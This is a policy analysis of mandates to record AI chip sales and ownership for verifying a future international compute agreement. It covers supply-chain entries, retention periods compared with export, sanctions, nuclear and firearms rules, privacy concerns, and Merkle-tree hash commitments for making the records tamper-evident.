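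The manufacturing entries must include defective dies, because an employee could otherwise steal good dies by marking them as defective, which would remove them from the count of chips made. Test files make this harder. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), the standard format records how the test facility sorted each die and keeps a history of changes to the file, so an investigator can look for dies marked defective that are missing from the scrap.

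A sale needs one entry from the seller at dispatch and another from the buyer on arrival. Without the buyer's entry, a dishonest seller could name an innocent company as the buyer and send the chips elsewhere. The two dates also show how long the chips were in transit. Remote location checks do not work during that time because the chips are switched off. A resale needs the same two entries. Installation then establishes which building the chips are actually in.

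Recording every move and lease would swamp the record. An inspector needs to know when a chip leaves a building, but a move between racks can stay in the operator's own asset register. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and one chip could have thousands of users in its lifetime. A sensible rule would require an entry for a rental only when the customer takes the server away or rents whole servers for several months, because other rentals don't change who has the chip.

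Claims of loss or destruction should require the strictest evidence, because they are the easiest way to explain away diverted chips. A company reporting a theft should keep the police report and insurance claim. A company that scraps chips should record each module's serial number and have the recycler sign the list, since a certificate for "two tonnes of electronic waste" proves very little. The draft treaty would forbid destruction without oversight. Baker suggests a cheaper alternative: making owners store old chips for a set period before destroying them, so that any chips they secretly kept instead would be obsolete.

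### What each company can know

No single company sees a chip's whole life, so the mandate has to give each one the part it can observe.

| Company | Entries it would keep | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Die codes by wafer, with test results | Who will buy the finished chip |
| Packager | Die codes in each finished part, including failures | Who will buy the finished chip |
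| Designer | Module serials linked to die codes; first sale or own use; warranty replacements | Later resales |
| Server maker | Module serials in each server; buyer | Where the buyer will install the server |
| Distributor | Serials received and sold; buyer | The end customer, if a reseller comes between |
| Reseller | Serials received and sold; declared owner and delivery site | What the customer does afterwards |
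| Data-center operator | Installation, moves, leases, repairs, loss and destruction | Whether the chip's earlier history is true |
| Landlord | Tenant, rooms, dates and electricity use | Models and serial numbers of the tenant's chips |

The duties at the top of the table would be the easiest to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a register covering chips from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips as of 2023. Convergence Analysis estimated in 2024 that registration at manufacture would require only two or three American vendors to comply, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. That market share counts chips for sale, so a mandate would also need to name the companies that design chips for their own use.

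The number of companies grows quickly further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe the resellers as numerous small firms around the world. Distributors rarely sell directly to the end customer, so their records will usually lead to a reseller. The reseller's records may be the only ones that identify the data center, but they are also the most likely to be missing.

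A mandate could reduce that risk by applying the record-keeping duty to each new buyer. Each seller would have to send the buyer a list of identifiers and a notice of what the buyer must record. The November 2026 export rule already has a similar notice requirement. According to National Law Review, an exporter shipping without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require permission from BIS. A notice wouldn't stop a dishonest reseller, but the reseller would find it hard to claim ignorance of the duty.

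Enforcing the duty abroad is harder. Convergence Analysis concluded that the United States would have to drastically expand its foreign direct product rule to require reports of sales between two foreign companies, and expected allies to object. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates. Until other governments impose the same duty, the last American seller should at least record the declared end customer.

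Inventory rules for all large data-center operators, including those in the United States, could be modeled on a requirement from an American program that has just been abolished. Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary export recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. But BIS did require them, along with reports every six months, from foreign data centers in its Data Center Validated End User program, which approved sites in advance to receive chips. Holland & Knight report that the November rule abolished the program.

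The word "operator" is ambiguous because several companies may share one data center. One may own the building, another guard it and another own the servers, while others manage the digital security or use the computing power. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how BIS split the program in two to reflect this. The server owner, or a contractor it names in writing, should be responsible for recording the chips.

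A data center landlord often cannot see inside a tenant's locked cages and should not have to guess what they contain, but it knows who the tenant is, which rooms the tenant uses and how much electricity the tenant draws. That is enough for a rough check of the tenant's chip records. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 1,000 H100s draw about 1 megawatt. If a tenant draws that much but has recorded only 400 H100s, the inspector should ask what else is in the room. Malaysia may soon collect the data for this kind of check. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers will have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use.

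### Which chips and owners to cover

A limit based on performance alone does not separate AI chips from gaming hardware. US export rules use a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 as one of their limits. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, just exceeds it, but so does the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Designers can also keep a chip under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 for the Chinese market. A published list of models, which a regulator can extend when a new chip appears, would avoid covering gamers and make it harder to design chips that escape the rules.

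The list of chips that must be recorded should keep older chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that developers are learning to train one model on a mix of hardware. Someone with a registered cluster just below a legal limit could add old, unregistered chips and exceed the limit undetected. The paper also gives a reason to think broad coverage would be effective, because training across scattered sites is less efficient and so needs more chips, which are hard to gather if most chips have a record.

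Proposals for international agreements set limits by cluster size, and the limits vary widely. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, while two other proposals would regulate clusters starting at 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so those two limits equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

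Exempting small sites from record-keeping would remove evidence where inspectors need it most, because sales records may be the only practical way to find those sites. Satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 or more H100s, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling.

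Owners can also split a large cluster between buildings. The November export rule is meant to prevent this by adding up the computing power of linked data centers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as one system. That test would be hard to apply years later, when the links may no longer exist. Adding up all the computing power that one ultimate owner holds would be simpler.

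Per-buyer limits have a similar weakness. The export rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, would have let each recipient get chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year under one exemption. That is about 1,700 H100s, so ten shell companies could together have collected 17,000 a year while each stayed within the limit.

Privacy, however, is a reason to require less of small owners. A university laboratory with two H100s poses little danger, and its staff may reasonably object to a government file on what they own. The mandate could meet much of this objection by treating sellers and owners differently. Sellers would record every chip on the list, however small the order. Owners with 16 chips or fewer in total would only have to keep the invoice and record any resale, while larger owners would keep the full set of entries. An investigator could still see from sellers'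 records that one address had received 70 shipments of 15 chips each. The small buyer's name would stay in the seller's files, where it already is for most sales.

A drafter who is unsure where to set the threshold for recording sales should err on the low side. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, and recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. A regulator can lower a limit on training overnight, but cannot create records of past sales that nobody had to document.

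### What it would cost

Storage would cost almost nothing. If 10 million chips each had ten one-kilobyte entries, the whole record would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Adding half a megabyte of scanned documents to every entry would bring the total to about 50 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

Labor would cost more. If each of those 100 million entries took a clerk one minute, the work would take about 1.7 million hours. At $50 an hour, that is about $83 million, or about 0.03% of the price of the chips if each costs $30,000. Barcode scanners and network tools would record much of the data automatically, so the actual cost of writing the entries could be far lower. Correcting mistakes would be harder to automate. If 1% of the entries were wrong and each took an hour to investigate, correcting them would cost another $50 million. These assumptions are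 illustrative, but they suggest that a drafter should worry less about the number of fields than about how often companies will fill them in wrongly.

Published cost estimates for related measures are also modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite under $1 million to develop firmware for remote location checks, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers that the chips would respond to. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be no higher than the cost states already accept for nuclear inspections. Neither estimate includes the clerical work of keeping sales and repair records.

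Keeping these records would also be harder for small resellers than for large cloud companies. A large cloud company already tracks its hardware by serial number and would mostly need to stop deleting old entries. A reseller with five employees might have to copy serial numbers from boxes by hand, and would make more mistakes. A common file format would help both. Nvidia or the server maker would send the list of identifiers with each shipment, each later seller would pass it on, and the reseller would only have to add the buyer, the site and the date.

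## How long the records must last

Inspectors can use a record only if it survives until they have finished checking the first inventory under an agreement. A drafter cannot know when that will be, but can work out what each possible term would achieve:

years of retention needed = year the first audit ends − year of the sale

As an illustration with invented dates, suppose that an agreement enters into force in 2032 and that inspectors finish auditing the baseline inventory in 2034. A distributor that sells a chip in 2026 must then keep the sales record for eight years. A five-year term would let the distributor delete it in 2031, before the agreement exists. A ten-year term would preserve it until 2036, which just suffices, because a delay of more than two years would use up the margin. Chips sold earlier need longer:

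| Year of sale | Years needed | Five-year term ends | Ten-year term ends | Fifteen-year term ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 2028, too early | 2033, too early | 2038 |
| 2026 | 8 | 2031, too early | 2036 | 2041 |
| 2029 | 5 | 2034, with no margin | 2039 | 2044 |

The two years allowed for the audit are a guess. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for its safeguards agreements, requires a state to send its initial report on its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. If a chip agreement had a similar deadline, auditors would spend most of the two years checking the declarations.

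### How long a chip stays useful

The records must also last as long as the chip is worth hiding. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty give the typical life of an AI chip as only a few years, but the hardware itself seems to last longer. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 96% of chips would still work after ten years, although failures probably become more common with age.

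Owners more often retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Company accounts give a rough idea of when owners expect to do this. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Companies use these figures only to spread the purchase price over several years of accounts, and a server can keep running after its book value reaches zero. In 2025 the largest cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020.

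A chip that its first owner no longer wants may suit a buyer with cheap electricity or a small budget. It may be even more useful to a country that cannot buy new chips. If the first owner sells after five or six years, a five-year retention term lets the original seller delete its records at about the time the chip is most likely to change hands.

Old chips matter less to an inspector than new ones because they make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. But some proposed agreements would regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s, a threshold low enough to cover a few pallets of ten-year-old servers.

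### When the clock starts

Two rules that both require records to be kept for five years can end on very different dates, depending on when the five years start. In the June 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, § 762.6 counts five years from the latest of the export, any known re-export, transfer within a country, transshipment or diversion, and any other termination of the transaction.

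If an exporter shipped a chip in March 2023 and knows of nothing that has happened to it since, it may discard its records starting in March 2028. If it knows that the buyer resold the chip abroad in June 2025, it must keep them until June 2030. Because only "known" events extend the period, sellers who don't ask about resales can discard their records sooner. Section 762.6 does not specify whose knowledge counts, but if each company goes by its own, a freight forwarder that never heard of the resale could discard its copy more than two years before the exporter.

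"Termination of the transaction" is also open to argument. If the exporter agreed to service the server until 2027, a prosecutor might say that the transaction ended then and the exporter must keep the records until 2032. The exporter's lawyer would presumably say the transaction ended on delivery and payment.

The Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, counts the retention period more simply, from the date of export. Everyone involved in the export, including the carrier, must keep the shipping documents for five years, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*. The Census Bureau's *Record Retention* (2013) listed five-year terms at BIS and the State Department as well as its own. Under the Census rule, if another agency sets a longer term, that term applies, so BIS could lengthen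 its term for AI chips without a change to the Census rule.

A drafter could instead start the retention period when the chip is destroyed. If the owner of the March 2023 chip destroyed it in March 2031, a five-year term would run until March 2036, eight years later than under the EAR. The records need to outlast the chip because an inspector subtracts retired chips from the number made and must be able to check that they were retired.

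Sellers rarely learn when a customer scraps a chip, so they would rarely know when this retention period starts. To be sure of complying, a seller would have to keep every record forever, though careless sellers would assume that old chips were gone. The period would never start for a stolen chip. An owner could also falsely report that a chip was destroyed, wait five years and then lawfully delete the evidence.

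US sanctions law has a similar retention period but applies it only to people who can see the event that starts it. The Federal Register's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties* (2024) sets out the rule, which comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs most sanctions. Anyone who makes a transaction subject to OFAC's rules must keep a record of it for ten years. Anyone who holds blocked property, such as a frozen bank account, must keep records for as long as it stays blocked and for ten years after its release. A bank that freezes an account in 2026 and releases it in 2040 would keep the file until 2050. The bank can follow this rule because it releases the account itself and so knows the date.

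BIS has also required exporters to record what finally happens to their goods, at least for one country. Under a special rule in Part 762, certain exporters to Libya who hold a specific OFAC license must record where in Libya the buyer will use the items, who else may have temporary access, and when the items are used up, destroyed, sent to a third country or returned to the United States. The rule does not specify how exporters should get this information.

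A sensible rule would set different retention periods for sellers and owners of AI chips. Foundries, designers, server makers, distributors and resellers would keep each record for fifteen years after their own last transaction involving the chip. Data-center operators would keep their records for as long as they have the chip and for ten years afterward. If governments signed an agreement before these periods ended, no one could delete any records until inspectors had audited the first inventory. Under the timetable above, fifteen years would cover even chips sold in 2023, with four years to spare.

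The law should also specify when the retention period starts for a file that covers many chips. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) found that gun dealers were confused about when they could destroy a ledger containing sales from several years. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule, would start the retention period at the most recent sale in the ledger. The same approach would suit a distributor's spreadsheets.

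### What other laws chose, and why

In April 2024 Congress doubled the time the government has to bring a case under the two main sanctions statutes, from five years to ten. OFAC's final rule, *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), lengthened the recordkeeping term to ten years to match. Five years had been the general limit for such civil cases, which may also be why BIS chose a five-year term. Keeping records until the last date on which someone might need them would also work well for chip records, where that date is the end of the first audit.

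The closest precedent appears to be the five-year retention period in the IAEA's model agreement, because inspectors use those records to verify an arms control treaty, but the IAEA also receives regular reports from states. States report changes in their inventories within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and the agency keeps a running inventory and sends each state a statement of it twice a year. By the time a nuclear plant may delete a record, the IAEA should have had the main figures from it for years. Under a retention mandate, companies would not send their records to anyone, so they could delete the only copies when the retention period ended.

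The IAEA's duty to monitor the material also lasts much longer than five years. It generally ends only when the material has been used up, has become practically irrecoverable or has moved into certain non-nuclear uses. For spent fuel buried underground, it continues for as long as the safeguards agreement is in force. *Long-Term Information Management (LTIM) of Safeguards Data at Repositories* (Haddal, 2016) found that most countries considering underground repositories agreed on preserving the records, potentially for 100 years or more, but that nobody had set a specific term.

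The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to keep records for ten years of the arms exports they authorize or carry out. Its text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), lists preventing the diversion of weapons among its aims but does not explain the choice of ten years. States are only "encouraged" to record imports. If a chip agreement followed the same rule, an inspector would have proof that 5,000 chips left one country but might have nothing to show that they arrived in another.

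UN member states chose longer terms for small arms. UNIDIR's *The International Tracing Instrument* explains that states adopted the instrument in December 2005 to help one another trace illicit weapons. According to the Small Arms Survey (2006), states must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all others, including import and export records, for at least 20. A rifle can work for decades, so a short term would be of little use. The extra ten years for manufacturing records also make sense, because every trace depends on knowing who made the gun. Some countries set longer terms. Italy's Permanent Mission to the United Nations (2016), in *Record Keeping [Import and Export]*, gave its national term for transfer records as 50 years. However, records help only if the weapon can be identified, and UNIDIR reports that persistent problems, including with identifying and marking weapons,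 have kept states from fully applying the instrument.

US firearms law is the most useful comparison, because the government has changed the retention period twice, proposed a third change, and counted how often investigators use old records. At first, dealers had to keep sales records permanently. In 1985 ATF cut the term to 20 years, reasoning that investigators seldom needed older records. In 2022 it required dealers to keep records until they closed their businesses, and in May 2026 it proposed a term of 20 or 30 years. Manufacturers and importers would still have to permanently keep records of the guns they make or import. ATF says that prosecutors still need these records and that the records rarely identify a private owner.

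ATF supports its latest proposal with figures on traces, the searches that lead from a gun found at a crime to its first buyer. In fiscal year 2024, about 11% of successful traces used records more than 20 years old, down from 27% in 2014. The share dropped mainly because investigators completed more than twice as many traces in total. The number of traces using records that old fell only from 56,620 to 49,920. About 20,500 of the 2024 traces used records between 20 and 30 years old, and 29,377 used older ones.

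The argument that old records can be deleted because they are rarely used is weaker for chips than for guns. Police trace guns one at a time, and half of those traced between 2017 and 2021 had been bought less than about three and a half years earlier. An inspector taking a baseline inventory has to account for every chip at once. If companies have deleted the records for a tenth of all chips, the inspector cannot trace those chips, however rarely anyone asked about them before.

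| Rule | Minimum term | When it starts | What the records are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules (EAR) | 5 years | Latest of the export, a known later movement or the end of the transaction | Enforcing export controls |
| US sanctions rule, 2025 | 10 years | Transaction, or release of blocked property | Bringing cases within the legal time limit |
| IAEA model agreement | 5 years | Not stated | Checking states' regular reports |
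| Arms Trade Treaty | 10 years | Not stated | Regulating arms exports and preventing diversion |
| UN tracing instrument | 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest | Not stated | Tracing illicit weapons |
| US gun dealers since 2022 | Until the business closes | Not applicable | Tracing guns used in crimes |
| US gun dealers, 2026 proposal | 20 or 30 years | Sale | The same, at lower cost |

### The case for deleting sooner

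European law may require companies to delete some records that a US rule requires them to keep. A commenter on OFAC's ten-year rule made this objection on behalf of banks. The commenter said Article 40 of the EU's 2015 money laundering directive requires banks to delete transaction records five years after a customer relationship ends, or five years after the transaction for an occasional customer, because the EU treats the data as personal.

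OFAC acknowledged a "potential tension" between the two sets of rules but changed nothing. It replied that General Factor K of its enforcement guidelines already allows for conflicts of law when it assesses an apparent violation. A European bank that deletes a file after five years therefore has no exemption, but it can ask OFAC to count the conflict in its favor. Barnes & Thornburg's *OFAC Final Rule Extends Recordkeeping Requirements to 10 Years* (2025) says this confirms that the conflict would not excuse a breach. That is firmer than OFAC's own wording, though a cautious company would assume it when planning.

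Article 40 covers money laundering and would not normally apply to a server reseller. The reseller would instead be limited by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. A legal duty to keep records can be that purpose, but only if it comes from EU or member-state law. A US mandate would therefore not be enough by itself, and the EU would need to pass its own.

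Most of the information an inspector needs is not personal data. Serial numbers, limited companies' names and data center addresses do not identify private individuals, though the names of salespeople, technicians and sole traders do. Companies could delete employees' names after five years and keep everything else for fifteen. A drafter who puts the longer term in part 762 would have to expressly permit this deletion, because § 762.5 requires copies to reproduce all the information in the original, and a copy with the names blacked out would not comply.

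Longer retention also exposes more data to theft. A long-established distributor would hold three times as many years of sales records under a fifteen-year term as under a five-year one. The oldest records are usually the least sensitive, since many of the chips they cover will have been moved or scrapped, but customer lists and the addresses of long-lived sites may stay sensitive for much longer.

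The two agencies disagree about the cost. OFAC called the burden of going from five years to ten minimal because companies probably keep such records anyway, and estimated that the change would add no time to about 2.5 million responses a year. OFAC assumed this rather than measuring it, and one commenter asked for a delay to buy storage and change procedures. OFAC refused because companies had already had six months' notice. ATF, by contrast, counts the cost to 128,960 licensed gun businesses as a reason to shorten their retention period. OFAC's rule covers banks with large compliance departments, while many gun dealers are small shops that keep paper forms. Chip resellers are more like the shops, though they start with electronic invoices.

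Some opponents object to long retention on principle. Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026) reports a gun-rights group's view that long-term government storage of sales records amounts to a national gun registry, which federal law forbids. Everytown for Gun Safety's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) opposes the same ATF proposal because it would allow dealers, and require ATF, to destroy millions of records that police need for tracing. The privacy objection is weaker for AI chips because their owners are mostly companies, but it is still a reason to set a fixed date for deleting the records if no agreement has been reached by then.

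### Records that are already ageing

By the end of 2026, exporters could discard their files on the A100s they shipped in 2020 and most of 2021, unless they knew the chips had later been moved. They could do the same in late 2027 for the first H100s, which were exported in late 2022.

A retention rule that takes effect late can leave a gap in the records, as OFAC's did. Congress allowed the government to pursue violations going back to late April 2019, but OFAC's ten-year recordkeeping rule took effect only on 12 March 2025. By then, a company could lawfully have discarded its files on transactions from the first ten months or so of that span. OFAC can still bring cases over those transactions until 2029 or 2030, possibly without the documents.

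BIS can prevent some of this without a new law, because companies are not allowed to destroy records that a government agency has requested, even informally. It could write to Nvidia, the main server makers and the three large distributors, asking for their export records for named chip models since 2020.

Such a letter might be too vague to bind anyone if it demanded everything about AI chips, because § 762.6 refers to a request for "a certain record or records". A list of models and dates would be safer. Sales within the United States mostly fall outside part 762. The officials who imposed the freeze, or their successors, can also lift it with another letter.

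Congress could do the same job more reliably with a short law forbidding companies from deleting any existing record of a domestic or foreign AI chip sale while a full mandate is being drafted. The law should not require anyone to reconstruct lost documents, because clerks working from memory would introduce errors that verifiers could mistake for evidence.

If the sales records no longer exist, the best substitute is a dated inventory in which each operator lists the serial numbers of the chips it holds on a particular day, wherever they came from. If a data center in Ohio listed 4,000 A100s on 1 July 2027, an inspector in 2033 would know who had them on that day and could ask where they went, even without knowing who sold them. The inventory would miss any chip that its owner had hidden before the inventory date.

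### When a company closes, merges or changes systems

Many of the companies required to keep records for fifteen years will go out of business before the period ends. Part 762 does not specify who takes over an exporter's records when that happens. If a reseller that stores its archive in a rented cloud account fails in 2029, the provider could delete the archive once the bills go unpaid.

Under US gun law, a dealer who closes for good must deliver the required records to ATF within 30 days. If another licensed dealer takes over the business, the records go to the successor instead. ATF was receiving about 6.8 million records a month in fiscal year 2025 and held about 1.3 billion images. It stores them in a form that staff cannot search by name, because Congress has forbidden it to build a registry of gun owners.

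Old gun records survive mainly in this archive. In 2024, 48,319 traces used closed dealers' records that were more than 20 years old, and 49,920 successful traces used records of that age from any source. If the two figures are comparable, nearly all of those successful traces relied on closed dealers' files. ATF was keeping these files indefinitely in 2021, but its proposal would make it destroy them too. ATF defends the proposal by saying that only 0.26% of traces in 2021 failed because a dealer had destroyed records after 20 years. That figure doesn't include the traces that would fail if ATF also destroyed closed dealers' files.

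A chip mandate could copy the 30-day deadline and send the files to whichever custodian the law names. Noticing that a company has closed would be harder. ATF licenses gun dealers and can see when one stops trading, but nobody licenses chip resellers. The distributors that supply them would notice when orders stop and could be required to report it. A failing company would also have to hand over its records when it has the least staff and money. An archive in the common file format would help, since a liquidator with no technical knowledge could transfer it in an afternoon.

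In a merger, the surviving company should inherit the records and duties of both companies. When a company sells only part of its business, such as one data center with its servers, the buyer needs the chips' earlier history, and the seller has to keep its own copy to show what it handed over. The sale contract should list the serial numbers of the chips at the site on the day it changes hands.

Companies that stay in business will still replace their software, probably more than once in fifteen years. Haddal warns that digital files can become unreadable as hardware and programs go out of date, and that shared network drives are a common weak point. Her recommendations for nuclear waste records would also suit chip records. Companies would review the archive every five to ten years and keep three copies of the most important data in two formats, with one copy at another site. Departing records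 officers would go through the files with their successors before handing them over.

Section 762.5 already sets conditions for electronic copies. The system must be able to print every record, log who changed what and when, and help staff find related records held in other systems. A chip mandate should also require a company, before it switches off an old system, to check that the new one has the same number of entries and to look up a random sample of serial numbers in both. The company should compare the entire table linking module serial numbers to die codes, because if it is damaged, inspectors can no longer match the foundry's records to the chips they find.

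## Keeping the records unaltered and confidential

A company can keep a record for the full fifteen years but falsify it before an inspection. Suppose a distributor sells 200 servers to a shell company in 2028. In 2032, while governments are negotiating, an employee replaces the buyer's name with that of a firm that has since closed. An inspector in 2033 would see an ordinary invoice. US export rules require a log of changes, but the distributor keeps that log on its own computers, where an administrator could probably edit it too.

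Managers may not know about such a change. Cankaya cites a case from August 2025, when Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC's screens. Photographing a screen takes less access than altering a database, so the case is only indirect evidence about tampering. A government could also order a company to change its files. Cankaya doubts that access controls, audit logs and backups would stop a state-backed insider.

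Suspicion of tampering can make even an honest record useless. Once governments are arguing over who has how many chips, a rival can claim that TSMC altered its files under pressure, and TSMC would struggle to disprove it. A fingerprint of the files, published years before the dispute, would show that they had not been changed since. This is Cankaya's main reason for acting early.

### One fingerprint for ten million records

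A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. SHA-256, a widely used US standard, always produces 32 bytes. If someone changes one digit of a serial number, the hash changes completely, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore publish a file's hash today and keep the file private. If it gives an inspector a file with that hash in 2033, the inspector knows the contents haven't changed. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment.

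A single hash of a whole archive would be clumsy, because the company would have to hand over everything to prove one sale. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. With eight records, it works as follows:

1. The company hashes each record separately, which gives eight hashes, h1 to h8.
2. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair. Hashing h1 and h2 together gives h12, and so on, which leaves four hashes.
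3. It pairs and hashes again, which leaves h1234 and h5678, and once more, which leaves a single hash, the root.
4. It publishes the root and keeps everything else.

To prove that record 3 was in the archive, the company gives the inspector that record and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The inspector hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies this procedure for website certificates. It also requires one marker in front of a record before hashing and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off two joined hashes as a record.

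Each doubling of the archive adds only one hash to the proof:

hashes in a proof = log₂(number of records), rounded up

For 10 million records the logarithm is about 23.3, so a proof needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. For 100 million records it needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

The root also needs a date that the company cannot alter. Publishing the root in several newspapers, or in a public log that outsiders copy, would provide one. Publication proves that the records existed by that day, but the company could have prepared them much earlier, which matters if an inventory is supposed to describe a site on 1 July 2027. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a remedy as part of a plan for North Korea to declare its nuclear sites in sealed form. An outside party supplies a random number, and the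 declaring state includes it in the data it hashes. If an agency released such a number on the morning of 1 July, no company could have computed its commitment before then.

### TSMC's list of chips

Cankaya wants TSMC to put the identifiers of all its chips into a Merkle tree and publish a new root each time it adds a batch. TSMC would not disclose the identifiers or the batch size, but could later reveal individual entries to inspectors with clearance. He argues that the United States and China would each distrust a list kept by a company that the other controls, and that TSMC's list would avoid this problem. Beijing may consider a Taiwanese company less neutral than he does. The list would also omit AI chips made by Chinese foundries.

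The proposal depends on TSMC having a complete list. Cankaya states this as fact in his title, but he infers it, just as he infers that TSMC writes a code into each AI chip. TSMC does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied either. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability* supports the inference about the codes, reporting that digital dies typically carry them. This does not show whether TSMC has kept every code since 2020.

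Amkor, which packages chips for other companies, kept its data on individual devices for at least 15 years for carmakers' suppliers and other automotive customers, but for five years for commercial customers, according to its *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019). If TSMC kept its data on Nvidia's chips for five years, the data on the first A100s would already be gone.

A foundry's list may also cover only dies, not the packages they go into. UTAC's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Semiconductors* (2023) explains that a die's place on the wafer is linked to its place in the package when a machine attaches the die, and that UTAC, another packager, stores this link on its own servers. TSMC packages many AI chips itself and may hold both the list and the links. Where another company does the packaging, that company would need to commit to its own table of links. Nvidia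 would need to do the same with the table that links module serial numbers to die codes. Otherwise, someone could change which package or module a die is matched to without altering TSMC's list.

Cankaya says the commitment would cost practically nothing. That is a fair estimate of the computing cost, since a laptop can hash 10 million short records in seconds. Finding the old files and getting lawyers to approve publication would take longer.

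### What a matching hash leaves open

If a distributor enters a false buyer in 2028 and publishes the root that evening, the proof will still verify even though the record is false. The distributor could also leave some chips out. Cankaya considers this possibility for TSMC and finds it contrived, because a government would have had to order secret chips before it had much reason to want them, and silence everyone who knew. The argument is persuasive for chips already made, but it weakens with each year that governments expect an agreement. It also doesn't cover resellers, some of whom already have reasons to lie. Only independent counts can test whether a list is complete.

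Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, relies on each country's self-interest to keep its records accurate. The prototype lets the United States and Russia exchange sealed records of each warhead, drawn from the databases they use to manage their own arsenals. A country that corrupted its database might lose track of a warhead, and a second, fake database would be costly to maintain. A large cloud company has a similar motive because its technicians need an accurate asset register, but a broker who sells the servers and never sees them again lacks that motive.

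Public scrutiny can expose false records, as it does with website certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. Under Certificate Transparency, the companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the logs do not prevent a false certificate, but the website's owner can spot it and complain. Chip records would be secret, so a company falsely named as a buyer would have no way to notice.

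A dishonest company might also prepare two archives, publish a root for each in different places, and later open whichever suits it. Laurie and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which a log's operator shows different people inconsistent versions of the log. A mandate could require each company to publish one root per month, with all roots in the same public place.

That would not stop a company from entering the same chip twice in one archive, with different buyers. Philippe and colleagues' design could be adapted to prevent this. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea and give every point its own place in the tree, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. The state can then prove whether it declared a site at any coordinates an inspector names. If a chip's identifier likewise fixed its place in the tree, a seller could not list the chip twice, and could prove that it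 had never listed a chip that an inspector found elsewhere. There are too many possible identifiers to store a place for each, but Philippe and colleagues note that other cryptographic structures avoid storing the empty places.

A hash conceals a record only from people who cannot guess the record's contents, and die codes follow a pattern. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit code made up of the die's lot, wafer and coordinates. Suppose a foundry numbered its lots up to one million, with 25 wafers in a lot and 60 large dies on a wafer. That makes 1.5 billion possible codes, and a good graphics card can compute 10 billion hashes a second. Even if each record also named one of 1,000 likely buyers and one of 365 dates, the card could try every combination in about 15 hours. Keeping every hash except the root of the hash tree private does not fully prevent this, because the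 proof that record 3 is in the tree includes the hash of record 4.

The company should therefore add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and reveal that value only when it opens the record. At 32 bytes each, the values for 10 million records would take up 320 megabytes. Perry's system saves the state this space by calculating every value from one secret key, but anyone who steals the key can again guess what a record contains and check the guess against its hash.

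Nobody can rebuild a record or its random value from the published hash, so a company that loses either can no longer prove what the record said. Even slight damage can matter. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced the retirement of a certificate log with more than 65 million entries because a single bit had flipped in the stored hash of one entry. Repairing it would have meant finding data to fit the damaged hash, which is considered infeasible. O'Brien found no evidence that the operator was at fault and mentioned hardware faults and cosmic rays as possible causes.

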